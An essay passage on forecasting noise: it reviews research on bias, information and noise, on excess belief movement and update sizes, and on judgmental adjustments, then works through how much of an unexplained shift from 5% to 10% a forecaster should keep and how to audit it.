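To apply this to real questions, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal relevant to an event into one normally distributed total, Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster acts on her own impression of that total, Z, and the model defines three quantities:

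$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\qquad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\qquad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$$

A forecaster with information of 1 would be omniscient, while one with noise of 1 would respond to an amount of irrelevant material equal to all the relevant material that exists.

They fitted the model to yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. To find out how much each quantity contributed to superforecasters' better Brier scores, they changed one at a time from the ordinary forecasters' value to the superforecasters' value. The result depends on which one changes first, so they averaged over all six possible orders. The last column here gives each contribution as a share of the total:

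| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (positive means expecting too much change) | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

Lower noise accounts for half of superforecasters' advantage, even over ordinary forecasters who had training and worked in teams. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more by controlling random error than by reading the news with unusual insight. They suspect that training reduces noise by giving people a better feel for numbers, making them less likely to use 90% and 95% interchangeably.

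The model estimates noise for a whole group and counts any variation unrelated to outcomes, so these figures don't measure how much one person's answers would vary if she repeated them. If one forecaster always trusts a worthless economic indicator and another always trusts a worthless poll, the model treats their disagreement as noise, even though each might give the same answer every time. The superforecasters were also selected for past accuracy and worked in elite teams, so the comparison can't show what would happen to an ordinary forecaster who simply became more consistent.

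Averaging several people's forecasts is one way to reduce both kinds of noise. In a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and make better use of information.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A forecaster can also look for noise in how her forecasts change over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require repeated questions or knowledge of the evidence she saw. It is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should be getting closer to an answer.

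They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecast moves from p to p′. The movement, minus the fall in uncertainty, simplifies neatly:

$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p')$$

If the forecaster obeys the reflection principle, her next forecast p′ will on average equal p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of every later revision, so her total expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Because no uncertainty remains once the question is resolved, the expected movement from her first forecast to resolution is p(1 − p), where p is that first forecast.

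Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with another game of two coins, in which a person watches both tosses in turn and forecasts two heads:

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Head, tail | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tail, head | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tail, tail | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. No single case has a movement of 3/16, so the test has to use averages.

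Noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If every forecast contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, each revision adds 2σ² to the expected movement. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 30% throughout, but her answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each revision adds 0.005, so twenty revisions add 0.1, nearly half of her starting uncertainty of 0.21.

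Extreme volatility can be detected even in forecasts on a single question. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a question starting at 50%, total movement (the sum of squared changes) should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that limit.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 Good Judgment Project volunteers made about 291 events. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. This tendency was a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or 1% once very small trades were removed.

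However, noise is only one possible cause of excess movement. The right-hand side of the equation is positive when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, and several habits produce that drift. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who gave each new piece of evidence 15% too much weight in log odds moved their forecasts 16% too much. People who lost 5% of their earlier log odds at each step, as if slowly forgetting what they knew, moved theirs 14% too much. Random reporting errors of up to about 10 points either way added only 8% to movement, and in one simulation rounding to the nearest 10% added 9%.

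Random error alone could explain the volunteers' 20% only if the error had a standard deviation of about 13 points when the underlying belief was 50%. Augenblick and Rabin think that is far too large for mistakes in reporting a belief. It would be less surprising if the beliefs themselves fluctuated, which is a fault they want the test to detect.

### Small updates and better forecasts

One possible remedy for forecasters who move too much is to make smaller changes. Atanasov and colleagues studied this in 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone on 481 questions. The volunteers made about two forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 20 percentage points per update. Superforecasters working in teams made about five forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 points.

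The researchers divided the 515 volunteers by the size and frequency of their updates on half of the questions, then measured their accuracy and calibration on the other half.

| Usual updates | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 |

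Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were clearly the best. Atanasov and colleagues ran a version of the movement test and found almost no excess movement among people who made small updates, but a lot among people who made large ones.

But shrinking everyone's updates would have made the forecasts less accurate overall. The researchers recalculated each person's forecasts as if every update had been up to 30% smaller or larger, then scored the last forecast on each question. Smaller updates made Brier scores as much as 4% worse, while updates 20 to 30% larger made them 0.3% better. Larger updates would have improved scores for 65% of the volunteers, and smaller updates for only 25%.

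So the volunteers seem to have moved too much and updated too little. Poor opening forecasts could explain both. Suppose a forecaster opens at 10% on a set of questions where the evidence supports 30%, then moves to 20% before they close, and 30% of the events happen. Her updates were too small, since moving to 30% would have improved the average Brier score of her last forecasts from 0.44 to 0.42. But her movement, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, averages 0.23, which is more than her starting uncertainty of 0.09. She has too much movement because she started too close to zero, and a better first forecast would fix this.

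Noise makes such openings more common, because random error spreads forecasts too far towards 0% and 100%. This also fits the evidence on first forecasts. Volunteers who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters began no more accurate than others but finished more accurate. Zigzags add to the problem for people who revise often. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 70%, back to 45% and up to 70% again has moved a lot but may still be short of the 80% that the evidence supports. The recalculation left out these detours because it scored only final forecasts.

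The forecaster therefore shouldn't pull her 10% back towards 5% just because good forecasters make small changes. Small changes work only if the earlier number was good, and her 5% may not have been. Sticking to the same number isn't a sign of skill either, since volunteers who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

Her five-point shift is larger than it looks, because it amounts to 0.75 in log odds. The average volunteer's 20-point update would be 0.85 if it went from 50% to 70%, and a superforecaster's 11-point update from 50% would be only 0.45.

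### When the direction of change is predictable

A related method looks for the opposite fault, where beliefs drift away from 50%. In December 2025 He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied it to language models that reason in writing before they answer. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value, as a credence should be under the reflection principle.) They compared a model's belief before and after each step of reasoning and fitted a line:

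$$\text{change in belief}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{earlier belief}+\text{error}$$

The score, β₁, should be zero. A positive score means that a model tends to become surer of what it already thought. On forecasting questions, the score for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.037, so a model that started a step at 90% would typically rise by about 3 points relative to one that started at 10%.

Across all subjects, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, although the models received no new evidence while they reasoned. In forecasting, Brier scores tended to be worse when the score was further from zero. He et al. tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so the results may not carry over to newer systems. They also had another model judge how strongly each passage expressed a belief, so the results may not carry over to stated probabilities.

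The division into bias, information and noise also applies to language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with different scoring rules as rewards. Training on the Brier score improved forecasts by adding information but hardly reduced noise, while a logarithmic rule reduced noise considerably.

A person could calculate the same score from her own records. If she tends to raise her high forecasts and lower her low ones after thinking for an afternoon without new evidence, she is talking herself into what she already believed. This habit can't explain a move from 5% to 10%, because that move is towards 50%.

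### Why movement says little about low probabilities

The movement test needs a lot of data, which accumulates very slowly when probabilities are low. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when total movement, across all the questions in a dataset, is at least 3. A change of 5 percentage points contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, so the forecaster would need about 1,200 changes like hers, which would take a century at one a month. Someone who makes 20-point changes would need only 75.

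She could reach the threshold sooner with questions that have already been answered. For those, the rule requires the starting uncertainties to add up to at least 3, which takes about 64 questions that began at 5%. But only about three of those events would probably happen, and their jumps to 100% would make up most of the movement, so one more or one fewer would change the result considerably.

The same problem makes a record with little movement hard to interpret. A sensible forecaster might put the risk of a sudden catastrophe at 5% and lower her figure very slightly each year that nothing happens. If no catastrophe comes, her total movement will be close to zero, far below the average of 0.0475 that the formula gives. In the 5% of cases where a catastrophe does come, a single jump will add between 0.9 and 1, which brings the average up to 0.0475. So 95% of the time she will seem to have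 moved too little, even though she has done nothing wrong. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for this reason, the test cannot establish that a forecaster moved too little on a single question.

Squaring percentage points also hides large changes near zero. A rise from 0.1% to 5% counts for slightly less than a rise from 50% to 55%, although it takes much stronger evidence. Augenblick and Rabin note that the same rule holds for other measures of movement. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, which they pair with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. By that divergence, the rise from 0.1% to 5% counts for about 30 times as much as the rise from 50% to 55%. Using it would make changes in the forecaster's small probabilities easier to see, but most of the expected movement would still come from rare events that she may never see. For a credence that stays between 5%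 and 10%, she can learn more about her noise by answering the same question again a week later.

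## How much of an unexplained shift to keep

Once the forecaster has measured her noise by answering the same questions twice, she can use the result to decide how much of her move from 5% to 10% to keep. She also needs a model of where her shifts come from. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the answer depends on her assumptions.

### A model in log odds

Suppose that over five months, tacit or forgotten evidence changes the log odds she ought to hold by a random amount with variance S. Noise adds another random amount, with variance V, to the shift she sees. The two amounts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

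If her January estimate was exactly what her evidence supported, all the noise is in the June estimate, and her best guess keeps this share of the shift:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{S}{S+V}$$

This is the fraction of the variance in her shifts that comes from information. If the informative part has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the noise has one of 0.5, then S is 0.16 and V is 0.25. She should keep 0.16/0.41, or 39%, of the shift, which makes her forecast 6.6%.

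But she has no reason to think that she was free of noise in January. Suppose instead that the two estimates are equally noisy, with variance V/2 each, and that she has no other information about where she should have started. She now has two imperfect guides to what her evidence supports in June. The June estimate is off by its own noise, V/2. The January estimate is off by its own noise and also by whatever has changed since, which makes V/2 + S. The best average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, so the weight on June is

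$$\text{share kept}=\frac{S+V/2}{S+V}$$

With the same numbers, she keeps 70% of the shift (0.285/0.41) and ends at 8.1%. The table shows both versions for different amounts of information, with the noise held at 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the informative part | Share kept if January was exact | Forecast | Share kept if both were equally noisy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 50% | 7.1% |
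| 0.2 | 14% | 5.5% | 57% | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 6.6% | 70% | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 8.3% | 86% | 9.1% |

### Why going back to 5% is not neutral

In the top row, the forecaster has learned nothing since January, but she should still move to 7.1% if both estimates were equally noisy. She has answered the same question twice and has no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

Going back to 5% gives the June answer no weight, though it can feel like declining to take a position. Ignoring the June answer makes sense only if January's answer was free of error and nothing has changed since. If she had said 10% in January and 5% in June, the same habit would leave her at 10%, even though she would have the same two answers.

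How the forecaster made each estimate matters more than which she made first. If the noise has variance A in the old estimate and B in the new one, the share of the shift to keep is (S + A)/(S + A + B). Suppose she spent half a minute on the 5% and an afternoon on the 10%, so that A is 0.20 and B is 0.05. Even with no new information (S = 0), she should keep 80% of the shift, which gives 8.7%. If the 5% came from two weeks of documented work, A is close to zero and the first formula is nearly right.

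Outside information can also lower the answer again. Suppose she finds a historical base rate of 3% that neither of her figures took into account, and considers it about as reliable as one of her own answers. If she has learned nothing else since January, averaging the three figures in log odds gives 5.4%.

### Correcting for a known bias

The formulas assume that errors are as likely to be upward as downward. If the forecaster expects a bias, she should subtract it from the affected estimate before working out how much of the shift to keep. Suppose she was miserable in June and thinks this added 0.29 to her log odds, the size of the effect that severe pollution would have if her errors had a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 0.29 lowers her estimate from 10% to 7.7%, and keeping 70% of the remaining shift gives 6.7%.

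A bias that affected both estimates equally doesn't change the shift, but she still has to subtract it from the final figure. If she suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, she can treat it as extra noise. A bias that might have moved her June figure by about 0.3 in either direction adds 0.09 to that figure's variance, which lowers the share of the shift she keeps from 70% to 57% and the forecast to 7.5%.

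### What a model of the judge leaves out

A direct test of these formulas would need hundreds of unexplained shifts on questions with known answers. The closest substitute is research on the part of a person's judgment that a statistical model of that person can't reproduce. People should keep some of that part unless it is pure noise.

Psychologists study this with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A judge predicts some outcome from a set of cues, as when a clinician uses test scores to judge how likely a patient is to be psychotic. Researchers fit one linear regression that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judgment from the same cues. The judge's accuracy is then

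$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between judgments and outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, $R_s$ how well they predict the judgment, and G how closely the two regressions agree. C is the correlation between the part of the judgment and the part of the outcome that the regressions don't explain. It is above zero when the judge knows something that isn't among the cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that a linear formula can't copy.

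C is therefore only a rough measure of tacit evidence. A doctor who noticed that a patient was limping could easily say so, but if the researchers didn't record limps, the observation would count towards C.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55, and C averaged only 0.05. The average for C is low partly because many of the tasks were artificial. In those tasks, the outcome often depended only on the cues, and Karelaia and Hogarth usually took C to be zero when a paper didn't report it. When judges had to find or assess the cues for themselves, C averaged 0.13. It was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

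A judge who applied her own weights with perfect consistency would have an accuracy of $G R_e$, which averaged 0.64. Real judges averaged 0.55, so they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from knowledge their weights didn't capture.

The best-known demonstration is Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), which Kahneman and Klein cite as evidence of noise. It compared 29 clinicians with models of their judgments across 861 patients, and 86% of the models beat the clinicians they were based on. The typical correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the models. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still beat the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

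A model that ignores the rest of the judgment keeps a share of zero, and a clinician who trusts herself completely keeps 100%. The lens model implies that the best share usually lies in between. Suppose someone predicts the outcome from two inputs, the modelled part of a judgment and the part left over. The weight on the leftover part, divided by the weight on the modelled part, is

$$\frac{C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,/\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}{G\,R_e/R_s}$$

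Applied to the published averages, this gives roughly the following:

| Judges | C | Share of the leftover part worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.03 | 3% |
| Experts (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.17 | 34% |
| A typical clinician (Goldberg) | 0.08 | 27% |
| The average of all 29 clinicians (Goldberg) | 0.13 | 69% |

In the last two rows, the share rises as noise falls, as it does in the formulas for the forecaster. Averaging the judgments of 29 clinicians removed most of their individual noise, so a larger share of what the model couldn't reproduce was information. This may be why modelling didn't help the group. The averaged judgments correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them correlated 0.33.

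These shares are rough because they come from averages over very different tasks, and the experts and novices did not do the same tasks. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error. Getting the share right improves accuracy only slightly. For Goldberg's typical clinician, keeping 27% would raise the correlation from the model's 0.31 to about 0.32.

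### Rare decisive facts

Paul Meehl, who collected the patient records that Goldberg used, gave a famous example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should disregard the formula, because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data and so have no weight in it.

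Over hundreds of evenings, C could be close to zero even for someone who knows about the broken leg, because that knowledge matters on only one evening. So C can be low on average even if an occasional hunch deserves complete trust. But the forecaster could normally name a fact as striking as a broken leg, so a shift she can't explain probably doesn't come from one, unless she has forgotten the fact.

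If information arrives in rare, large pieces, the share she keeps should depend on the size of the shift. Suppose only one unexplained shift in ten contains real information, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that noise still has a standard deviation of 0.5 and affects both estimates equally. She should then keep about 52% of a shift of 0.25 and 54% of her shift of 0.75, which would take her to 7.3%. But she should keep 89% of a shift of 2, such as a move from 5% to 28%, because noise alone would hardly ever produce one that large.

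### Managers and sales planners

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared a statistical model, managers' judgment and a combination of the two in five real business forecasting situations. The combination did best in all five. It explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two inputs alone, an improvement of 16%. They also examined a simple rule that gives the model and the manager 50% weight each.

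Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test scores that went into the models. Managers can know things that a database doesn't contain, so their judgment can add more. Seifert and Hadida (2013), in *On the relative importance of linear model and human judge(s)*, object that research on the 50:50 rule has neglected the structure of the task, the expertise of the judges and the number of judges. Unlike a manager, the forecaster produces both figures herself, so they may share errors that averaging won't remove.

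A larger body of evidence concerns people who adjust statistical forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected over 60,000 forecasts of product sales at four companies. At three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

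An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, reports how often planners at the three manufacturers moved a forecast in the right direction. They did so for 55% of small upward changes and 74% of large ones, and for 63% of small downward changes and 79% of large ones. (The fourth company was a retailer whose staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much they would sell.)

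Fildes and Goodwin (2007) say in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that size matters because a large change "takes some nerve", so planners make one only when they have good information, such as news of a big promotion. They suspect that many small changes are tweaks people make to show they are doing their job. This reasoning limits what the forecaster can conclude from the size of her own shift, because nobody will hold her accountable if her private estimate doubles, and she can't identify any information that would justify the change.

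Fildes and colleagues also tested a fixed share. They halved every adjustment and checked the result on later data that they had held back. For the manufacturers, the errors as a percentage of actual sales were:

| | Statistical forecast alone | With the full adjustment | With half the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustments, mean error | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% |
| Upward adjustments, median error | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% |
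| Downward adjustments, mean error | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% |
| Downward adjustments, median error | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% |

Keeping half of the change gave the lowest median error for both upward and downward changes, although a single company accounted for the downward result. Judged by mean error, which a few huge errors can dominate, halving the downward changes was a bad mistake. Planners had sometimes known that sales were about to collapse when the statistical forecast was far too high, and making only half the correction left most of the error. A fixed share can therefore work well in the typical case but fail badly in the rare cases that matter most.

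The difference between upward and downward changes suggests optimism about sales, a bias that should be subtracted. A forecaster whose unexplained rises turn out worse than her unexplained falls should likewise keep less of the rises, instead of shrinking both equally. When researchers uniformly shrank the updates of Good Judgment Project volunteers, accuracy got worse.

Refusing to make small changes doesn't seem to work either. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smallest half of the adjustments, the manufacturers' mean error rose for both upward and downward adjustments. A review of the field, *Forecasting* (2020), describes an experiment in which preventing people from making small adjustments was ineffective.

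### Later studies

More recent studies also find that people's adjustments contain information, but it is less clear that large ones are safe to keep. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners who could change an AI system's sales forecasts. Large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. By contrast, *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023), which compared people and chatbots on a similar task, found that smaller adjustments were often associated with larger errors.

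*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically reduced bias and error for just over half of the products. This result varied between datasets and supports adjustment much less strongly than the 2009 result did.

Results are better in some other settings. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that economists who adjusted their models' output improved it more often than not. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment in which letting people adjust the inputs to an automated system raised profits by an average of 4.92%. People in all these studies could often state their reasons, so the results probably overstate the value of changes that nobody can explain.

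### Which inputs the forecaster could estimate

The forecaster can measure V, at least roughly. If she answers the same long-range questions twice, a week apart, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, V is 0.25. She can also look up her past unexplained shifts over periods of about five months. If those have a standard deviation of 0.64, their variance is 0.41, and subtracting V leaves 0.16 for S.

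However, that 0.16 includes both information and slow influences that the week-apart test misses, such as a gloomy month or a season of repetitive reading. If half of the 0.16 came from these influences, and they affected both estimates equally, she would keep 60% of the shift instead of 70%, and her forecast would fall from 8.1% to 7.6%. She can only guess how much of the 0.16 comes from them unless she has outcomes to check her guess against.

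She can detect some biases from her records. If she re-estimates forty unrelated questions in June and her estimates have risen by an average of 0.29 in log odds, the rise is nearly three times the standard error of about 0.1, and a shared cause such as mood is a plausible explanation. (Even an ideal forecaster's log odds needn't show an average change of exactly zero, because the reflection principle applies to probabilities. At 5%, it implies an average fall in log odds of about 0.07 when S is 0.16.) But she couldn't detect a bias this way if it was the same in January and June, or if it affected only her estimates of catastrophe.

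She could also build a model of herself, as Goldberg did with his clinicians, by fitting her past forecasts to facts she recorded at the time. She would need forecasts on many similar questions, but not their outcomes. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, calls such models "improper" because their weights don't come from fitting the outcomes. If the model still gave about 5% when she entered June's facts, she would know that her shift didn't come from her usual response to those facts, but not whether it was insight or noise.

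With enough resolved questions, she could skip S and V and estimate the share to keep directly, by fitting a logistic regression that predicts each outcome from her old log odds and her unexplained shift. The coefficient on the shift is the share. If her shifts have a standard deviation of 0.64, she would need about 100 questions near 50%, or nearly 400 near 7%, to get the coefficient's standard error down to 0.3. Even then, the estimate would be too imprecise to tell whether she should keep half of a shift or all of it. Reducing the error to 0.15 would take four times as many questions.

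## How to audit a shift that has no stated reason

The forecaster has good reason to look for the cause of her move from 5% to 10%, because how much of the move she should keep depends on it. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure below as a whole, but there is evidence for most of its steps. The order of the steps matters because some of them can change the estimate she is trying to explain.

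### Write down the number, then the suspects

She should record the 10%, the date and the answer format before she thinks about why her estimate rose. Looking for reasons can change a judgment, as it did for the students who tasted jam. If she looks for reasons first, she may audit a number that the search produced.

She should list her recent moods, any figures she has seen for the risk, and any claims she has met repeatedly, along with their original sources, on the same day. People rarely notice influences they wouldn't expect to matter, so she should work through a fixed list and check her calendar and browser history. Naming an influence can weaken it. Students discounted their sadness once they could blame it on the room, and people who saw overlapping reports did better once researchers pointed out the original guesses.

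Everyone has moods and sees numbers, though, so almost any shift will have possible causes of this kind. The forecaster should fill in the same list on a few days when her forecast hasn't moved. If the influences on those lists look just as strong, the list from June is little evidence of what caused the shift.

### Answer again after a delay

Next she should leave the question alone for about three weeks and then answer it again without looking at either earlier figure. Mixing it in with twenty other questions will make the old numbers harder to recall.

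The main support for this step is Vul and Pashler's finding that the average of a person's two guesses beats either guess alone. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 students, using a plan they had registered in advance. Both studies asked eight factual questions with percentages as answers. These are the average squared errors:

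| Study | Delay | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Gain over first guess | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% | 0.28 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% | 0.34 |

Averaging the two guesses helped in every group, but only the original study found a clearly larger gain over the first guess when there was a delay between them. The second guess was always worse than the first, perhaps because people had to give a different answer. So the forecaster should average her new answer with the 10% instead of replacing the 10%.

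The effect was smaller outside the laboratory, as van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. They analysed 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a giant champagne glass, from competitions that a Dutch casino chain ran for a prize of €100,000. Averaging a player's first two guesses improved on the first by only 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations. Delay did seem to help here. The correlation between the two guesses was above 0.8 when players entered them together and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks, and waiting made averaging more useful. (Players chose when to guess again, so other differences between them may have contributed.)

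Even an unlimited number of guesses from one player would have been barely better than one guess each from two players, because each player's consistent error had about twice the variance of the random error.

If the forecaster's new answer is close to 5%, her 10% was probably mostly noise. If she says 10% again, the shift has lasted three weeks, but a long gloomy spell or a remembered anchor could last that long too. She may also tend to give consistent answers. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) gave people a little practice with feedback at estimating numbers of asterisks. The participants' answers then varied so little that averaging them gained nothing.

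### Argue against the new number

She should argue with herself only after giving her second answer, since arguing earlier would have influenced it. Psychologists call this considering the opposite. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people research on the death penalty. People became less one-sided when asked how they would have judged each study if it had come out the other way, but not when asked to be fair and unbiased. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by an anchor after listing arguments against it.

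The method's effect on accuracy is less clear. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then assumed their first answer was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too high or too low, and gave a second answer. Averaging the two answers reduced the typical error by 4.1% (d = 0.53). The reduction was only 0.3% for students who simply answered again, and 7.1% when the researchers averaged a student's first answer with another student's.

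White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, objected that students who simply answered again often repeated their first answer, which by itself lowered their score on the measure of improvement. The advantage disappeared with measures that weren't affected by repeated answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, agreed that the result depends on the measure but defended the one they had used.

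A later experiment, reported by Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had the same problem. The researchers asked 285 people about the lifespans, brain weights and other properties of animals. Considering the opposite was better than answering again (d = 0.40) if they left out the fifth of people who gained most and the fifth who gained least, but not if they included everyone. Considering the opposite improved the typical answer for 44% of the people who used it and worsened it for 34%.

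The instruction to ask whether the first guess was too high or too low may do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) tested this question in nine studies with 8,465 people, reported in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*. In their laboratory study, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 55% of the time without the question and 49% of the time with it. The question made people more likely to move further from the middle of the scale, and most first guesses were already too far from it. When the right answer was extreme, the same tendency helped. A forecaster at 10% who asks herself this question may therefore drift towards zero, which helps only if the risk is tiny.

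Another suggestion is to answer as someone you often disagree with would. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2022) reported that this helped in five experiments with 6,425 people, but a reanalysis, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, called the benefit illusory. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* found in further experiments that the method helped on hard questions and hurt on easier ones. A forecaster of catastrophes should be particularly wary, because a poster, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* (van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2020), reports that the method does much worse when the true answer is close to 0% or 100%. She can use an imagined opponent to find arguments, but she shouldn't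 average the opponent's number into her forecast.

She also shouldn't take feeling surer afterwards as a good sign. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) asked people for a final answer after two earlier ones. People who had considered the opposite became more confident, but their final answers were no more accurate than their first.

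### Ask narrower questions

A change in one part of a forecast is easier to trace than a change in the whole. Suppose that in January the forecaster gave a 40% chance that tools for engineering viruses would become cheap and widely available. She put the risk of a catastrophe at 11% if they did and 1% if they didn't, which gives 0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 1% = 5%. Her total could have risen to 10% in at least two ways:

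| | Chance of cheap tools | Risk with them | Risk without them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| June, if she now expects the tools | 90% | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| June, if she now fears them more | 40% | 23.5% | 1% | 10% |

In the second row, she has changed her mind about technology, and she can spend an afternoon checking whether anything has happened to justify that. In the third, she has changed her mind about how well the world would cope, so she should look at what she has read about vaccines and public health.

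This works best if she recorded the parts in January. If she didn't, she can only ask which of her June answers surprises her. She should also compare each part with its earlier value and not treat their new sum as a better forecast, because listing the routes to a catastrophe tends to inflate the total.

Some indirect evidence supports this step. Gomilsek and colleagues told another group to think of two similar animals they knew well, make estimates for those, and use those estimates to revise their first answer. This group did better than people who simply answered again, whether or not the researchers left out the extremes.

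### Put the feeling into words

If she still has only a vague sense of alarm, she could try Focusing, a technique that the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin described in a 1978 book of that name. She would sit quietly and notice how the whole problem feels in her body, which Gendlin called the "felt sense". She would then describe it with a word, phrase or image, check the description against the feeling, and adjust it until it fits, which often brings relief. Some forecasters use the technique, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, has taught it.

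The evidence for Focusing comes from psychotherapy. Gendlin and his colleagues noticed that clients who spoke from this kind of inner feeling tended to do better. That doesn't show that Focusing caused the improvement, and even if it did, a client can get better without correctly identifying the cause of a feeling. No well-known experiment has tested whether Focusing makes forecasts more accurate.

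This method can produce a plausible but invented reason, because its test of success is whether the words feel right, and people readily accept explanations of choices they never made. "Nobody is in charge of these laboratories" might bring relief because it is vivid and easy to say. The forecaster should treat such a phrase as a hypothesis to check. If it explains her shift, her estimate for laboratory accidents should have risen more than her estimate for nuclear war.

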